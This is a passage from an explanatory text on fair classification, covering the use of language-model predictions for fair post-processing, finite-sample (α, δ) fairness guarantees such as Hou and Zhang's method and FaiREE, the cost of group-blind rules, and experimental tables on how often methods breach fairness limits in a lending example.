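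A model's owner may not release every probability. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, too few to cover all 28 occupations, so the researchers gave each missing occupation a log probability of −50. If an interface returns no probabilities, they suggest sampling several answers or asking the model to state its confidence.

They compared this approach with fitting the fair classifier to the open models' internal representations (4,096 numbers per person in the smaller Llama) and, for tabular data, with fitting it to the original records. The five tasks were two census income tasks, COMPAS, the biographies, and detecting toxic online comments, grouped by the religions they mention. They used 2,000 to 20,000 training examples per task. They scored each method by its accuracy across a range of gaps, giving small gaps extra weight, and repeated the comparison with two fair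 training methods in place of LinearPost.

The model's predictions worked better than its internal representations, and in some cases better than the original records. The size of the training set explains much of this. On the older census data, the predictions worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, since there were only four numbers per person to learn from. With more examples, results from the predictions stopped improving. The original records surpassed them first, and the internal representations were best with the most data, up to 20,000 examples. Results generally improved with more capable models.

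Xian and colleagues also tested whether the questions about group were necessary by fitting the fair classifiers to the outcome predictions alone. The results were worse in nearly all cases, as the theory of the fairness risk suggests. The exceptions were COMPAS, the biographies and the toxic comments. On COMPAS, the models predicted race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, where chance is 50%, so asking added little. In the biographies, sex could be predicted from the probabilities of the 28 occupations with a balanced accuracy of 88%, compared with 99.6% when the models were asked directly.

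## Guaranteeing the fairness limit with a stated probability

A bank may have to keep the gap between groups below a fixed limit, for example under a legal settlement. If it solves the empirical program with that limit as the tolerance α, the true gap will often exceed the limit. The program minimises mistakes, so whenever a smaller gap would mean more mistakes, the solution's gap on the sample equals α. Sampling error then puts the true gap above α about half of the time.

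Equalized odds makes this worse because it limits two gaps. In the worked example with a tolerance of 0.05, both gaps reach 0.05 on the sample. They depend on different people, so their errors are nearly independent, and at least one true gap exceeds 0.05 in about three samples out of four. With 1,000 people in each cell, the excess is usually one or two percentage points.

The gap between training and test violations can be much larger when cells are small. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness* (2018) reports a case with constraints on 16 regions, some of which had very little data. Violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 on the training data and from 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data.

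### A stricter tolerance on the sample

The bank can fix this by solving the program with a tolerance of α minus a safety margin. The margin must cover any amount by which the sample is likely to understate the true gap. *Fair Regression* (2019) instead loosens the sample tolerance slightly, as described earlier, which lets the true gap exceed the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin. If r is the true rate in a cell and r̂ is its estimate from m people, then

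P(|r̂ − r| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

For four cells of m people each, the chance that any estimated rate is off by more than t is at most 8 exp(−2mt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 160 / 2m), which is 0.050 for 1,000 people per cell. Remapping never increases the error in a rate, and each gap is the difference between two rates, so with at least 95% probability the bank knows both gaps to within about 0.10, whichever remapping it chooses. To guarantee a limit, the bank must set the sample tolerance about 0.10 below it. The tolerance can't be negative, so the bank can't guarantee a limit below about 0.10 this way.

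The table shows the margin for different sample sizes. The last column gives the error rate in the worked example at a limit of 0.10, if the sample rates equal the true rates.

| People per cell | Error in each rate (t) | Margin (2t) | Error rate at a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.101 | 0.20 | Cannot certify |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.10 | Cannot quite certify |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 27.6% |
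| 16,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 27.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 26.8% |
| Rates known exactly | 0 | 0 | 26.6% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is larger than necessary. For one fixed rule with rates near one half, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.05 with 1,000 people per cell.

A bank with too little data can still certify a smaller limit if it relies less on the classifier. An error in a cell's rate is multiplied by |u − v|, so the margin for a remapping is only t(|u₀ − v₀| + |u₁ − v₁|). Adding this term to each gap keeps the program linear. The program always has a solution because a remapping with u = v in both groups has zero margin. With 1,000 people per cell and a limit of 0.05, the best certified remapping has an error rate of about 37%, compared with 27.6% if the bank knew the rates. Much of the difference comes from lotteries that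 ignore the classifier's output.

### The (α, δ) guarantee

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, build a safety margin into a correction that starts from scores. They call a method (α, δ)-fair if

P(unfairness ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the samples the bank might have drawn and any randomness in the method. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty leads to a rule that breaks the limit. Many earlier guarantees allow α plus an error that disappears only as the sample grows. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), for example, proves that its method's excess over the limit is at most of order 1/√n with high probability.

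For equal opportunity between two groups, the method has three steps.

1. On one part of the labelled data, the bank trains a model of each applicant's chance of repaying, η, and a model of how much approving the applicant would widen or narrow the gap, φ.
2. On the rest of the data, it measures the gap that the uncorrected rule leaves, and notes which group the rule favours.
3. It approves applicants for whom 2η − 1 > λφ. It raises the size of λ from zero until the sample gap falls to α minus the margin, and then stops.

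λ is a dual weight from LinearPost that penalizes unfairness. If the bank knows the group, φ is η divided by the share of the population who are good borrowers in that group, with a plus sign for the favoured group and a minus sign for the other. The rule then reduces to one threshold per group, with no randomization. If good borrowers in each group make up 25% of the population and λ is 0.1, the favoured group's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and the other's falls to 0.417.

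Hou and Zhang divide δ into δ_init, the chance that the models in step 1 are less accurate than their theory assumes, and δ_post, the chance that the correction fails because the second sample is misleading. Setting each to 0.025, rather than setting δ_post to the full 0.05, has little effect on the margin because the margin depends on δ_post only through a logarithm. If the bank knows the group, the fairness guarantee depends only on δ_post, and δ_init matters for accuracy.

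The correction chooses a single number on the second sample, so one margin can cover every value of λ, much as one bound covered every remapping of a yes-or-no output. The proved margin is enormous, however. For equal opportunity it is

Σₐ [ 72 √(2 ln(4e²) / mₐ) + √(ln(4/δ_post) / (2mₐ)) ]

where mₐ is the number of good borrowers sampled from group a. With 1,000 in each group, this comes to about 12, although no gap can exceed 1. A margin of 0.05 would take about 57 million good borrowers per group. Hou and Zhang say that they did not look for the tightest value. For known groups, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once and gives a margin of 0.094 with 1,000 people per cell, so the guarantee itself is practical even though the printed constant is not.

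### What "distribution-free" covers

The fairness guarantee holds for any distribution of applicants and scores. It holds even if the repayment model is badly wrong, because the bank measures the gap on labelled people, whereas LinearPost relies on predictions.

The guarantee still assumes that the second sample consists of independent draws from the population the rule will be applied to. It therefore doesn't cover a bank whose applicants change after the rule is fitted, or one whose records leave out the people it refused. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes and groups are correct, and that almost nobody falls exactly on the boundary of the rule. A small perturbation of continuous scores can ensure the last condition.

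If the bank can't use group membership, the limit must also be large enough to allow for people whose approval the model predicts will narrow the gap but actually widens it. This allowance depends on the unknown accuracy of the group predictor, so the condition for the guarantee is not fully distribution-free in this setting.

The term does not apply to accuracy. Hou and Zhang's bounds on excess loss assume that repayment chances change smoothly with the features, that few people are near the boundary, and that no relevant cell is very small.

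### The bound on excess loss

With probability at least 1 − δ, the method satisfies

excess loss ≤ C × [ λ\*ε + e₁^(1+γ) + (λ\*e₂)^(1+γ) ]

Here ε is the safety margin, λ\* is the size of the weight in the best fair rule, and e₁ and e₂ are the largest errors in the models of η and φ. The exponent γ is higher when fewer people are close to the boundary. The theorem does not cover classifiers whose uncorrected gap is very close to the limit.

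The first term is the accuracy lost by keeping the rule ε below the limit as a precaution, which is about λ\*ε. If the bank knows each applicant's group, λ\* is at most the fraction of the population who are good borrowers in the favoured group. When that fraction is 25%, each 0.01 below the limit adds at most 2.5 mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

Hou and Zhang also prove lower bounds for every (α, δ)-fair method. For known groups, the lower bound equals the one for classification with no fairness constraint. It matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when there are enough features relative to the smoothness of the repayment chances. The cost-of-care term, of order 1/√N for N total records, does not appear in the lower bound, but they conjecture that no method can avoid it.

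### The cost of group-blindness

Laws or contracts may forbid the bank from using the group to make decisions, even if the bank may use it for fitting. Hou and Zhang cite the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in college admissions. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, find that group-blind rules implicitly rely on an estimate of the group. LinearPost uses such an estimate explicitly.

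If the features reveal little about the group, changing any one decision barely moves the gap, so the bank has to change many decisions. The weight λ\* can then be of the order of 1/α. For a limit of α = 0.02, it may approach 50, whereas it never exceeds 1 if the bank knows the group. Xian and Zhao had already found this dependence on 1/α for their algorithm, and Hou and Zhang prove that no algorithm can avoid it.

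The group-blind lower bound also contains a term for the error in predicting the group, which shrinks slowly when there are many features. Under the simplest smoothness assumption, this error is of order N^(−1/4) for two features and N^(−1/12) for ten, or about 0.1 and 0.46 for 10,000 people, ignoring constants. Once the fairness limit is smaller than this error, there are populations for which the excess loss of any (α, δ)-fair group-blind method stops shrinking.

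Hou and Zhang's simulations show both drawbacks. They used 1,000 people for training and 1,000 for the correction, and limited the gap in true positive rates.

| Limit | Lowest possible error, group known | Their method, group known | Lowest possible error, group-blind | Their method, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 17.0% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 31.2% |

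Tightening the limit raises the lowest possible error by 0.6 points when the group is known and by 4.6 points when it isn't. The gap between the method's error and that minimum is also about twice as large when the group is unknown.

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) found that, when two fairness criteria had to hold exactly, leaving out group membership reduced accuracy by 3% on census income data and by 10% on law school data. Jagielski and colleagues showed that a small change in the data can also affect the accuracy of the best fair rule much more if the rule is group-blind.

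Group-blindness can even hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives a lending example in which the same feature predicts opposite things in the two groups, as having children does for men's and women's working hours. A bank that ignores group membership can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. If its break-even repayment probability is between 1/2 and 2/3, it lends to nobody, and both groups and the bank are worse off.

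### Exact probabilities and safety tests

The earlier method *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives the same kind of guarantee without a margin. It uses the scores of sampled people as thresholds. Suppose the bank sets a group's threshold at the 300th lowest score among 1,000 sampled good borrowers. For any continuous score, the true share of good borrowers below that threshold follows a known distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.014. *FaiREE* uses this distribution to calculate the probability that each pair of thresholds breaks the limit. It keeps the pairs with a probability of at most δ and picks the one with the fewest estimated mistakes.

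These probabilities are much less conservative than Hoeffding's inequality. If both groups have 1,000 sampled good borrowers and a sample true positive rate of 0.70, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.05 is only about 1.5%. But choosing the best of M pairs makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the proof divides δ by M. With 1,000 pairs, the smallest limit the bank can certify at equal sample rates rises from about 0.04 to 0.08, close to the 0.094 from the inequality that covers all thresholds.

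FaiREE has a minimum sample size per cell, the smallest whole number that is at least

ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − α) for equal opportunity, or ln(δ/4) / ln(1 − α) for equalized odds

With α = δ = 0.05, these are 72 and 86 people, before allowing for the choice among M pairs. Samples of this size ensure only that at least one pair of thresholds qualifies. That pair may set each group's threshold at its highest sampled score, which would refuse almost everybody, so a useful rule requires far more data.

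Seldonian algorithms, another family of methods, may return no solution. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes one that splits the data, chooses a candidate rule on one part, and runs a safety test on the other. It returns the candidate only if a high-confidence upper bound on its discrimination is below the limit. Because the test evaluates only one candidate, the bound needs no correction for searching over many rules. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) applies this approach to the features a model learns, and counts the output "No Solution Found" as fair. A method that always gave this output would meet the guarantee but be useless, so the paper also measures how often its algorithm returns a solution.

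Two papers from 2026 extend such guarantees to other kinds of predictor. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) bounds the fairness violation of numerical predictions. Its bound requires only unlabelled data and holds whatever the quality of the base model. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) bounds the true fairness gap of a random mixture of classifiers and of their majority vote.

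### How often the methods break the limit

Li and colleagues and Hou and Zhang each repeated their experiments many times with equal opportunity as the criterion. The table reports the average gap on test data and the gap that one run in twenty exceeded. If a method meets its guarantee at δ = 0.05, the second figure should be no higher than the limit. "Plug-in rule" is the method from *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints*, and FairBayes is an older method that sets group thresholds without allowing for sampling error.

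| Data | Limit | Method | Average gap | Exceeded in 1 run in 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Li and colleagues | 0.08 | FairBayes | 0.117 | 0.265 | 66.3% |
| | | FaiREE | 0.028 | 0.073 | 62.1% |
| Synthetic, Hou and Zhang, group known | 0.08 | Plug-in rule | 0.112 | 0.252 | 82.1% |
| | | Hou and Zhang | 0.035 | 0.078 | 81.7% |
| Synthetic, Hou and Zhang, group-blind | 0.08 | Plug-in rule | 0.097 | 0.202 | 72.8% |
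| | | Bias scores | 0.082 | 0.157 | 72.2% |
| | | Hou and Zhang | 0.043 | 0.091 | 68.8% |
| Census income, group-blind | 0.04 | Plug-in rule | 0.066 | 0.116 | 85.0% |
| | | Bias scores | 0.039 | 0.083 | 85.0% |
| | | Hou and Zhang | 0.028 | 0.059 | 84.9% |

Chen and colleagues' bias scores include no margin, so the average gap stays close to the limit and the gap often exceeds it. The plug-in rule does worse because it measures the gap with its own predictions of φ, which adds prediction error to the sampling error. Hardt and colleagues' correction enforces exact equality on the sample, but in Li and colleagues' synthetic data it still left an average gap of 0.061, and the gap exceeded 0.146 in one run in twenty.

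FaiREE stayed within its limit in at least 95% of runs in this experiment. It was about 4 points less accurate than FairBayes at a limit of 0.08, equally accurate at 0.12, and 2 points more accurate at 0.16. On census income data it lost almost no accuracy under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, its accuracy was 84.5% at a limit of 0.10 but only 51.2% at 0.07, which is worse than predicting a low income for everybody. FaiREE has only one threshold per group to equalize two rates, so probably only rules that nearly ignore the score qualify at strict limits.

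Hou and Zhang's method comes closer than its competitors to keeping the gap within the limit with the stated probability, but it doesn't always succeed. On the census data, the 95th percentile of the measured gap was above the limit at all four limits they tried, whether or not the method used the group. Their experiments replace the proved margin with a much smaller one, √(ln(1/δ) / n), where n is the total number of sampled people with outcome 1. This is about 0.03 on the census data. It ignores how those people are divided between the groups, and only about 600 of them are women, so the women's rate alone has a standard error of up to 0.02. The test data contain about as few high-income women, which adds noise to the measured gaps and makes some runs look worse than they were.

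Another simulation used 500 people to compute the correction, with about 60 of them in the smallest relevant cell. The fairness limit was 0.08, but one group-blind run in twenty had a gap above 0.137. A bank that wants the stated probability to hold should therefore compute its margin from the number of people in each cell.
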